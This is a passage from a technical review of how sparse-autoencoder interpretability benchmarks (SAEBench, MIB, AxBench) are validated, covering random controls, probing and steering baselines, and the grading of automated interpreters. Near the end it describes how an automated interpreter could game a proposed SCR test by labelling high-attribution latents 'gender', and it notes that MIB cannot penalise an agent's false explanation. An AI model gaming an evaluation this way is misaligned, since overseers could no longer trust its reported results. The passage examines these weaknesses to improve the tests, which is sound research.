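| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No restricted SAE matches the trained one on every metric. The 0.73 on RAVEL comes from the soft-frozen decoder, and the 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, whose RAVEL score is barely above the 0.5 that doing nothing would score. Taking the best of three controls for each metric therefore makes the controls look better than any one of them is. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the directions of the frozen decoder in the table to have the same covariance as real activations, so it isn't entirely random. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance was 0.430.

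The trained SAE clearly leads in probing with five latents. Korznikov and colleagues ran 60 statistical comparisons on one-latent probing and RAVEL across layers, models and designs, and the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of them. The other 19 are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good, because they used three seeds each.

The RAVEL comparison is informative at only one of the three layers tested. At the other two, the scores are too close to the score for doing nothing to show whether random parts are as good as trained ones. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512 and the restricted ones score between 0.491 and 0.509. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained one scores 0.533.

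### What the unfrozen parts learn

The frozen-decoder result on probing is less surprising than it looks, because probing uses only the encoder, which was trained in this SAE. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for this test. It scores 0.638, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing single entries of the residual stream at this layer without an SAE. The frozen encoder also did much worse on description scoring, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Both tests measure the encoder, and training it makes a real difference to the scores.

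The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than "near its random start" suggests. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction, training can turn it into:

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

Here $v$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. The latent could therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in a space of this size. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, but a latent can carry a large part of a feature without matching it that closely.

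The SAE reconstructs better with this freedom. From the same kind of random start, explained variance is 0.430 with a fully frozen decoder, 0.785 with a soft-frozen one and 0.852 with full training. The restricted movement therefore closes 84% of the gap between a fully frozen decoder and full training.

The best evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' argument comes from tightening the limit. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, at most 0.31 of each direction's length can be new. Explained variance falls to 0.691, but the RAVEL score falls only from 0.728 to 0.681. A high score evidently doesn't require accurate individual directions. This makes sense because RAVEL's mask can swap many latents at once, so many imprecise directions could together change the country the model gives for Paris.

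A high RAVEL or description score is therefore poor evidence that single decoder directions match the model's concepts, which matters to anyone who wants to label or steer individual latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design, on the same data and with several seeds, and comparing them on each metric. This takes four training runs instead of one, each about 12 hours on an A100 graphics card.

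### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations with 100 entries, made from 3,200 random feature directions with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had the right size and sparsity to find every feature.

In the more realistic version, some features fired thousands of times as often as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK SAEs recovered 43%.

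The gap between 71% and 7–9% arises partly because the SAEs found almost only the most common features. With the firing rates used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE that learned only those would miss nearly the whole dictionary but still represent much of each activation.

A second version, in which all features were equally common, rules out this explanation. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, but the BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. In this setting, good reconstruction is almost no evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

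The implications for language models are less clear. Packing 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions is an extreme case, and TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where restricted TopK SAEs again stayed close to the trained one. Rankings on synthetic data also differ between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues tried their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the worst feature recovery, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best. The two groups measured recovery differently, one averaging over all true features and the other over the SAE's latents.

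### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so one might expect their latents to be meaningless.

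On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the score fell almost to chance. This makes it unlikely that the judge was exploiting cues in the marks, since those cues should have raised the noise control's score too.

The latents on the random models had some meaning. A transformer with random weights still produces similar vectors for the same word, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "snake", and "the word snake" describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models, it was usually smaller and didn't grow. The description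 score didn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether a latent is easy to describe.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAEBench on Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained model scored much higher than SAEs on the random model on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on description scoring. SAEs on the random model scored higher on TPP.

SAEBench warns against reading too much into score differences between the trained model and the random one, since it was designed to compare SAEs on one model. A probe on the full residual stream gets 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the random model has a lower baseline on probing. The same problem affects SCR and TPP, which measure changes in a probe's accuracy. Some tests can't run on a random model at all, such as the unlearning test, which includes biology questions the model can't answer.

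A random model is a useful control for claims about what a trained model has learned, but it is less useful for ranking SAE designs, because one design can be better than another on both the random and the trained model.

### Settings that flatter a method

A method can also score well because of the settings its developers chose, such as the layer. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, moving the same kind of BatchTopK SAE from layer 12 to layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B raised one-latent probing accuracy from 0.721 to 0.806 and lowered the RAVEL score from 0.720 to 0.512. Both changes are larger than most differences between SAE designs. Researchers who tested a new SAE at layer 19 and compared it with an older score from layer 12 would report a large gain in probing accuracy even if the new SAE were no better.

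A higher L0, the average number of latents that fire per input, can also raise a score without a better interpretation. RAVEL, TPP and absorption scores all tend to improve as more latents fire, so a new design with an L0 of 300 may beat an old one with an L0 of 80 for that reason alone. Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing scores across the whole range. SCR and TPP also need to be measured with different numbers of latents removed.

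Less visible settings can change how well the test ranks SAEs. Chanin varied the batch size used to train SCR's biased probe on synthetic data. SCR's rank correlation with the SAEs' true quality was 0.72 at a batch size of 8, 0.79 at SAEBench's default of 16, 0.70 at 32 and 0.54 at 64. These figures come from a single seed.

Description scoring has especially many settings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE design did on all four scoring methods they tried. For the method closest to SAEBench's, on an SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, the corpus accounted for 50% of the variance and the design for 11%. The design's share may be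 small partly because the three designs they compared are about equally easy to describe.

Most of this instability is in individual latents. On Pythia-160M, the average score for the same method stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The highest-scoring latents presented in a paper may therefore mostly be ones that scored well by chance. van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a list of settings that every paper should report.

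Benchmark designers can also tune settings. *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for SAEs, subtracts a sparsity penalty from its interpretability score. It set the size of the penalty by searching for the value that agreed best with existing results, so its agreement with SAEBench is not independent evidence that either benchmark is right.

### Fitting a method to the test's concepts

SAEBench's labelled tests are easy to exploit because they cover few concepts and use public datasets. A developer could add 61 latents to an SAE with 65,000 and use labels to train one for each of the 35 sparse probing tasks and one for each letter of the alphabet. Sparse probing and absorption scores should then improve a lot, although more than 99.9% of the dictionary would be unchanged. Description scores would hardly change, since they are based on a random sample of latents.

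Nobody seems to have measured whether published SAEs are fitted to SAEBench in this way, even by accident. Chen measured a related problem in a judge instead of an SAE. The judge, a small model trained to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages, had mostly learned how Neuronpedia builds those passages. It lost 63% of its score on ordinary text, and the same kind of model trained without any descriptions still reached 83% of the original's score on held-out passages.

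Private test data, as in MIB, makes this kind of fitting harder. The concepts have to be new as well as the examples, because a latent trained to detect nurses will also work on new biographies of nurses. Ideally, the concepts are chosen after the SAE is finished.

The 113 datasets in sae-probes offer a partial check, because an SAE fitted to the original 35 tasks should do much better on those tasks than on the newer ones. The Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents is a useful reference point because its developers can't have fitted it to SAEBench, which came out later. With one latent, it scores 0.756 on the original tasks and 0.763 on the newer ones. A new SAE that scored much higher than this on the original tasks but not on the newer ones would be suspect. But sae-probes is now public too, so this check will become less reliable as developers start to optimise for it.

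A test on held-out data also needs a control. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that respond consistently when a prompt is reworded or reformatted. The latents they chose on one set of variants responded in the expected direction on another set 95.2% of the time. Random latents from the same pool of candidates did so 75.8% of the time, so most of the score didn't depend on careful selection.

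## Whether simpler methods do the same tasks better

A method that beats its random controls may still be a poor choice for the task. In SAEBench's one-latent probing test, a Gemma Scope SAE clearly beats single entries of the residual stream. But the test limits every probe to one number, and someone who wants to detect French text would probe the whole vector.

SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against other SAEs, so the one that scores best on its unlearning test could also be worse than a method outside the ranking. The test grew out of a study by Farrell and colleagues that, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, found SAEs less effective than ordinary baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

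Some researchers want to judge interpretability by what it lets people do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite Orgad and colleagues (2026) among recent calls for higher scientific standards and for more use of interpretability in model evaluations and other applications. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied a similar idea by looking for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability and comparing SAEs on it with well-built ordinary methods. They argue that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. This doesn't strictly follow, since methods improve, but repeated failures on such tasks would suggest that current SAEs miss something important.

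### Classifying text

Kantamneni and colleagues used their 113 datasets, the source of sae-probes, to test whether SAE probes help someone who already has ordinary probes. They trained five kinds of baseline on the activations of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents.

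For each dataset, they picked the probe with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. Adding probes to choose from can lower the recorded AUC. Suppose logistic regression gets 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.91 and 0.87. With the SAE probe added, it would be picked over logistic regression, and the recorded AUC would fall from 0.89 to 0.87.

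Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are noisy or the test data is shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
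| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test prompts | Often worse |

When data was plentiful, the SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and in the harder conditions they had the best score on up to 40. On average, they gave no benefit.

All the probes used layer 20, where the baselines did best, which may have biased the comparison. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, pointed out that a concept might occupy a few latents at some other layer. A baseline can make up for a bad layer by combining many weak signals, which a probe on a few latents can't do. Someone who replied agreed that this favours the baselines somewhat but expected the effect to be small.

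An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token. They report using 60 datasets for this comparison, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives these percentages. The percentages do match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the differences may come from a handful of datasets.

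Smith and colleagues chose a task with a clear use in AI safety, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to rely less on coincidences in the training data and so work better on new jailbreaks.

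A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstruction, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the new data. The loss can therefore be small on familiar data but much larger on new data. However, the linear probe scored 0.999, so no SAE could have shown a meaningful advantage on this task.

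### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

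For each concept, the training set has 72 texts that express it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that don't, taken from Gemma's ordinary responses. The detection test also includes harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, and its score is the AUROC.

In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while a method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A language model acts as the judge. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and writing fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

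$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A fluent poem that barely mentions baseball might get ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5, while an equally good poem without baseball gets 0. Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions per concept, using five to choose among 14 steering strengths and the other five to measure the result.

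The simplest steering method, difference-in-means, needs no gradient training. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds a multiple of the resulting direction $w$ to the model's activations:

$$w = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w$$

Steering with an SAE works the same way, with the latent's decoder direction as $w$. These are the averages over the four layers:

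| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to hidden vectors) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
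| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Full finetuning, which Wu and colleagues tried only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, scored 0.676 on steering.

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means at least 83% of its responses scored zero. Prompting was far ahead on the larger model, with about 1.07 at both layers.

Choosing the latent with labeled data removes most of the SAE's deficit in detection, so the published descriptions were probably a bigger problem than the latents. But a classifier that uses only word counts, and nothing from inside the model, scores almost the same as the best latent. Detection scores are therefore little help in judging which method gives a better understanding of the model. They don't predict steering performance either, since the linear probe was nearly the best at detection and one of the worst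 at steering.

CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for controlling the language in which a model answers, produced a similar ranking. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to the residual stream and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two methods used different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority because of the combined negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, known faults such as absorption, and a lack of convincing successes outside niche tasks. They kept SAEs as one of their tools and still considered further work on them valuable, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

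### Choosing latents by their effect

The steering results may be poor because researchers picked the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that detect something in the input from latents that change the output. One latent in Gemma-2 fires on the word "primary", but turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school". Another promotes words such as "hair", and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

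To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes. They turn the latent up strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of these tokens. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the change in this quantity:

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

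The output score needs only one run of the model per latent and no labelled texts. Latents whose activations closely matched the tokens they promote rarely had high output scores. This is a problem for anyone who selects latents for steering by their descriptions, because those descriptions usually come from the texts that activate the latent.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B:

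| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered result with the original AxBench figures. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Repeating the test without the filter raised the layer 31 score by 0.247, about three quarters of the apparent gain there. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this increase, which is much larger than the 0.018 by which difference-in-means beat SAEs at that layer in AxBench.

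The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover all concepts. The filter seems to identify latents that steer better, but the table doesn't show that SAEs nearly match LoRA on the same concepts.

Two papers from 2026 also find that results depend on which SAE latents are selected. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not work best. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to work about equally well, which suggests that when an SAE has split a concept into several latents, they should all be included.

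Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. Using posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, they matched each latent to the user-supplied tag that best fit how often the latent fired in a post. After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen latents with their usual descriptions did roughly as badly as before.

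This only partly reverses the AxBench result, because prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as the one by Arad and colleagues, because the tags are concepts that a latent already matched, while the LoRA score comes from other concepts. The tags may also be easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent and present this as a change from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept.

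The judge's scores are also open to doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly matched a label but that the judge gave 0 for the concept. In a small trial, students tended to give some higher scores than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

### Features built with labels

A simpler method can also provide an estimate of how well an SAE could do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They labelled each sentence with its repeated name, its other name and the order of the two, and used these labels to build a supervised dictionary whose features correspond to values of the three attributes. They first checked that the dictionary could reconstruct the activations well enough for the task, that a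 few edits made with it could change the model's answer, and that the meanings of its features fit their effects.

An SAE is then evaluated on the same tests. The editing test changes one name by removing some latents from the original activation and adding others from a sentence with the new name. These latents are chosen by a separate search for each sentence, regardless of what they seem to mean, so an SAE can do well even if it divides the information differently from a person. The test also measures how many latents change and how large the edit is, because replacing the whole activation would be trivial.

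The 2024 preprint of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* found that SAEs had interpretable latents but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. The 2025 conference version found newer designs, such as Gated and TopK SAEs, competitive with supervised features on both disentanglement and control. This is good evidence that the SAE design was partly responsible for the earlier result, though only for one task in a small model. On MIB's wider set of tasks, SAE features still did worse than DAS, another method that uses labels, on every variable tested in Gemma-2.

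### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

All these comparisons start with a concept someone has already named. For such a concept, a linear probe can search every direction in the activation, while an SAE adds no information and loses some. Commenters on both the DeepMind report and Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even a perfect SAE might therefore lose. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. On this view, SAEs are for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for.

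The best evidence for this view comes from finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected this and similar differences before the main comparison, and the corrections also helped the linear probe.

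Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those examples, a probe on the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was clearly more accurate than logistic regression. All three were trained on the faulty labels, but a probe on one latent has little capacity to fit their mistakes.

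Methods for discovering flaws in datasets also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could also pick out the mislabelled sentences. They ran another ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most to punctuation. This revealed the same flaw in the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts that an SAE latent had revealed. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels still consider SAEs more convenient, because tools such as Neuronpedia already exist. They also expect the ordinary probe to miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third strongest.

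In a discussion of the DeepMind report, Sam Marks, who led the *Sparse Feature Circuits* paper, argued that the probing results test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Because this could be false even if an SAE were perfect, Marks objected to treating the results as a test of SAEs at all. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs.

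Marks sees more promise in tasks where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. SHIFT, for example, removes a known gender bias without gender labels. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on the biographies used to test SHIFT. This makes SHIFT's success less impressive, although deleting words wouldn't help with a bias that has no obvious vocabulary. Another commenter doubted that isolating data would often be unavailable if people put as much effort into collecting it as they put into interpretability.

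### What a fair baseline must share

A fair comparison uses the same concepts and test examples for every method. If a filter discards some concepts, the baselines should be rerun on those that remain, and a second average should include the discarded ones. For example, if a filter keeps 40% of the concepts and their average steering score is 0.55, the average over all concepts is 0.22 when the discarded ones count as zero. If an SAE helped to clean a dataset, comparing the methods on the original data would show how much that help mattered.

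A fair comparison also requires giving the methods the same labels. In AxBench, difference-in-means used 144 labelled texts per concept, while the basic SAE method used only a description. Choosing the SAE latent with the same texts removed most of the gap in detection but none of it in steering. Jørgensen and Hansen used tagged posts for their latents, so the natural comparison would be with difference-in-means computed from those posts, which they did not include. For a task without labels, the comparison should be with methods that don't need them either, such as prompting or deleting words that appear on a list.

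Compute includes the search for good settings, so if one method gets 20 steering strengths and 20 instructions to tune on, the others should get a similar budget. The compute used to train an SAE is harder to compare, because one SAE covers thousands of concepts. Supervised directions can still be cheap at that scale. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated text, so 72 positive texts for each of 16,000 concepts would cost under $70.

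The methods being compared should have the same access to the model. If an SAE probe reads every token, the baseline should too, and each method should be able to use its best layer, chosen on validation data. Prompting is an exception because it needs no access to activations or weights. It is still a fair baseline for someone who only wants the model to write about baseball, and if it works as well as an SAE, that person has no reason to work with the model's internals.

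## What the suites can grade when the interpreter is an AI system

SAEBench and MIB score an SAE or a circuit the same way whether a person or an AI system produced it. This matters because AI systems are doing more of the interpretability work, an approach that Barez and colleagues list as one of six research orientations in the field. Such a system, called an automated interpreter here, can produce three outputs, and the suites grade only two.

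### Tools, located objects and explanations

An automated interpreter can train a tool, such as an SAE or a featurizer. It can locate part of the model, such as a circuit or the features that hold a variable. It can also write an explanation, from a one-line description of a latent to a long account of how the model performs a task. SAEBench grades SAEs, and MIB grades featurizers, circuits and located variables, but neither grades written explanations.

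Suppose an agent submits a good circuit for indirect object identification, with the explanation that the circuit picks whichever name comes first. That rule gives the right answer for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", but not if the sentence begins "When John and Mary". MIB computes its scores from the circuit alone, so the false explanation does not lower the agent's score.

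MIB's causal variable track tests claims about meaning, for example that certain features hold the carry in addition. But these claims come with the benchmark, and participants supply only the location and the features. A high score therefore shows that a system can find a variable someone else proposed, but doesn't show that it can work out for itself what the model computes.

SAEBench scores written descriptions of latents, but Karvonen and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini write all of them, so another AI system has no way to submit its own, however well it understands the latents.

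### The judge that SAEBench removed

One way to grade an explanation is to make a downstream task depend on it. An early version of SCR, the test that removes a cue such as gender from a biased classifier, came close to this. In their 2024 paper on erasure tasks, Karvonen and colleagues ranked latents by their effect on the biased classifier, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge what each one represented. The judge saw five passages on which the latent fired strongly and the five output tokens it most promoted, and rated how related the latent was to each concept from 0 to 4. The test then removed only latents that the judge rated as unrelated to the concept the classifier was supposed to use.

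The judge was moderately reliable. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and improved the prompt by looking at where the judge disagreed with their labels. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.44 could mean that the judge and the humans agreed on 80% of latents when chance alone would give 64%. These figures may be too high, since they seem to come from the same examples used to revise the prompt.

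SAEBench dropped the judge to reduce cost and avoid possible biases, and ranks latents with a gender probe instead. This was reasonable for comparing SAEs, because judging 20 latents for each of eight class pairs on 200 SAEs would take 32,000 judgements, and scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP.

However, those correlations compare SAEs that all had the same judge, so they don't show whether a better interpreter would have earned a better score. Without the judge, no step in SCR depends on what a latent means. Removing the judge also removed a safeguard, because a randomly initialised SAE then did relatively well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its L0 of about 9,000, in a model whose vectors have only 2,304 entries.

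### A version of SCR that grades descriptions

Restoring the old judge would not be enough, because it looked at raw examples and chose from a list that attribution scores had already narrowed down. A test of explanations would have to hide both. It could work like this:

1. The benchmark fixes one SAE and trains the biased probes as usual, but keeps the probes, labels and attribution scores hidden.
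2. The automated interpreter studies the SAE on ordinary text and submits a description of every latent.
3. The benchmark announces which concept to remove, such as gender.
4. A separate language model, the selector, picks up to 20 latents using only the descriptions.
5. The benchmark sets these latents to zero and computes the SCR score of the debiased classifier.

A false description worsens performance on the downstream task. If the interpreter describes a latent for nursing vocabulary as "female pronouns", the selector removes that latent, and the classifier loses information about professions but keeps its bias.

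The raw SCR score would still depend on the SAE, so the benchmark should place it between a floor and a ceiling. Shuffling the descriptions among the latents provides the floor, and selecting by attribution provides a natural ceiling:

$$\text{explanation score} = \frac{S_{\text{descriptions}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}}{S_{\text{attribution}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

Attribution gives an SCR score of about 0.36 on the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. If the shuffled descriptions gave 0.02 and the real ones gave 0.19, the explanation score would be (0.19 − 0.02)/(0.36 − 0.02), or 0.5. The explanation score could exceed 1 because attribution doesn't always find the best latents to remove.

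Chanin advises against using SCR to compare SAEs, but most of the objections matter less here because every interpreter works on the same SAE. Letting the selector pick fewer than 20 latents also avoids penalising an SAE that stores gender in a single latent. Noise is still a problem, since the SCR score at $N=20$ had a standard deviation of 0.011 in Chanin's repeated runs on this SAE. If two interpreters were run once each, their explanation scores would have to differ by about 0.13 for the difference to be reliable.

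### What this version would miss

The eight class pairs cover only two spurious concepts, gender and review sentiment. With 20 latents per pair, the selector picks at most 160 latents, or 1% of the dictionary. A false description of a chemistry latent would not lower the score unless it mentioned gender or sentiment. Running every pair in reverse, so that the selector removes the profession or product category instead, would add eight more distinctions.

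The test also scores a description only by whether it leads to the right decision. "Words about women" and "the pronoun 'she' at the start of a sentence" would both lead the selector to remove the latent, although at most one of them can be accurate. Descriptions would need to be more precise to distinguish related concepts, such as the accountants and attorneys in TPP.

For gender, a list of words may be enough, as Marks acknowledged for these biographies. The benchmark should therefore also run the selector on the five passages and five promoted tokens per latent that the 2024 judge saw. If written descriptions score no higher than this baseline, the interpreter has done little more than shorten the material.

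An interpreter that knows the concept in advance, such as gender, could cheat by collecting its own gender labels, computing attribution scores, and writing "gender" in the descriptions of the 20 highest-ranked latents, whatever they represent. Announcing the concept only after the interpreter submits its descriptions makes this harder, but only if the concept is new, and every participant already knows that SCR uses gender and sentiment.

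The selector could also cause a low score. The 2024 judge tended to rate latents 0 even when they were related to a concept. A selector might also work better with descriptions written by models from its own family than with those written by other models, so the benchmark should use several selectors.

Finally, the test covers what single latents represent, not how components work together. An explanation of a mechanism has to predict what the model will do in new cases. For example, the rule "the circuit picks the first name" fails when a prompt puts the repeated name first. To catch subtler errors, MIB could let the interpreter write the hypothesised algorithm, then compare the algorithm's predictions with the model's answers after hidden swaps. The benchmark would then have to restrict the featurizer, since a flexible enough one can make almost any algorithm fit.

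### How much description scores depend on the pipeline

A simpler option is to replace GPT-4o-mini's descriptions with the interpreter's in SAEBench's description test. A judge would then use each description to predict when its latent fires. But van der Ben and colleagues showed in July 2026 that such scores depend heavily on the rest of the evaluation pipeline.

The experiments, on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, had a target of about 250 latents each and changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They used four text corpora, five random draws of example passages, two models to write the descriptions (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), three paraphrases of each description, and three SAE designs. Gemini Flash did all the judging.

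Each description received four scores. Detection works much like SAEBench's test, while in fuzzing the judge assesses marked tokens instead of whole passages. In simulation, the judge predicts the latent's value on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations fall on passages that express the described concept.

| Model and scoring method | Corpus | Draw | Describer | Wording | SAE design |
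|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia: detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia: fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia: purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus: simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus: detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus: fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus: purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

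These shares of variance come from the paper's detailed breakdown. Its main text gives slightly different figures, such as 50% for the corpus and 11% for the design in detection on Apertus. Each row adds up to about 100% with stable differences between latents excluded, so the shares show only how the variance divides among these five factors.

Someone comparing SAEs wants a large design column, but the important column for grading interpreters is the describer, which accounts for only 5–11%. Its share might be larger with a wider range of describers, because Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini are both small models of similar ability. Even so, if two interpreters were tested on different corpora or different draws, their scores would mostly reflect the corpus and the draw.

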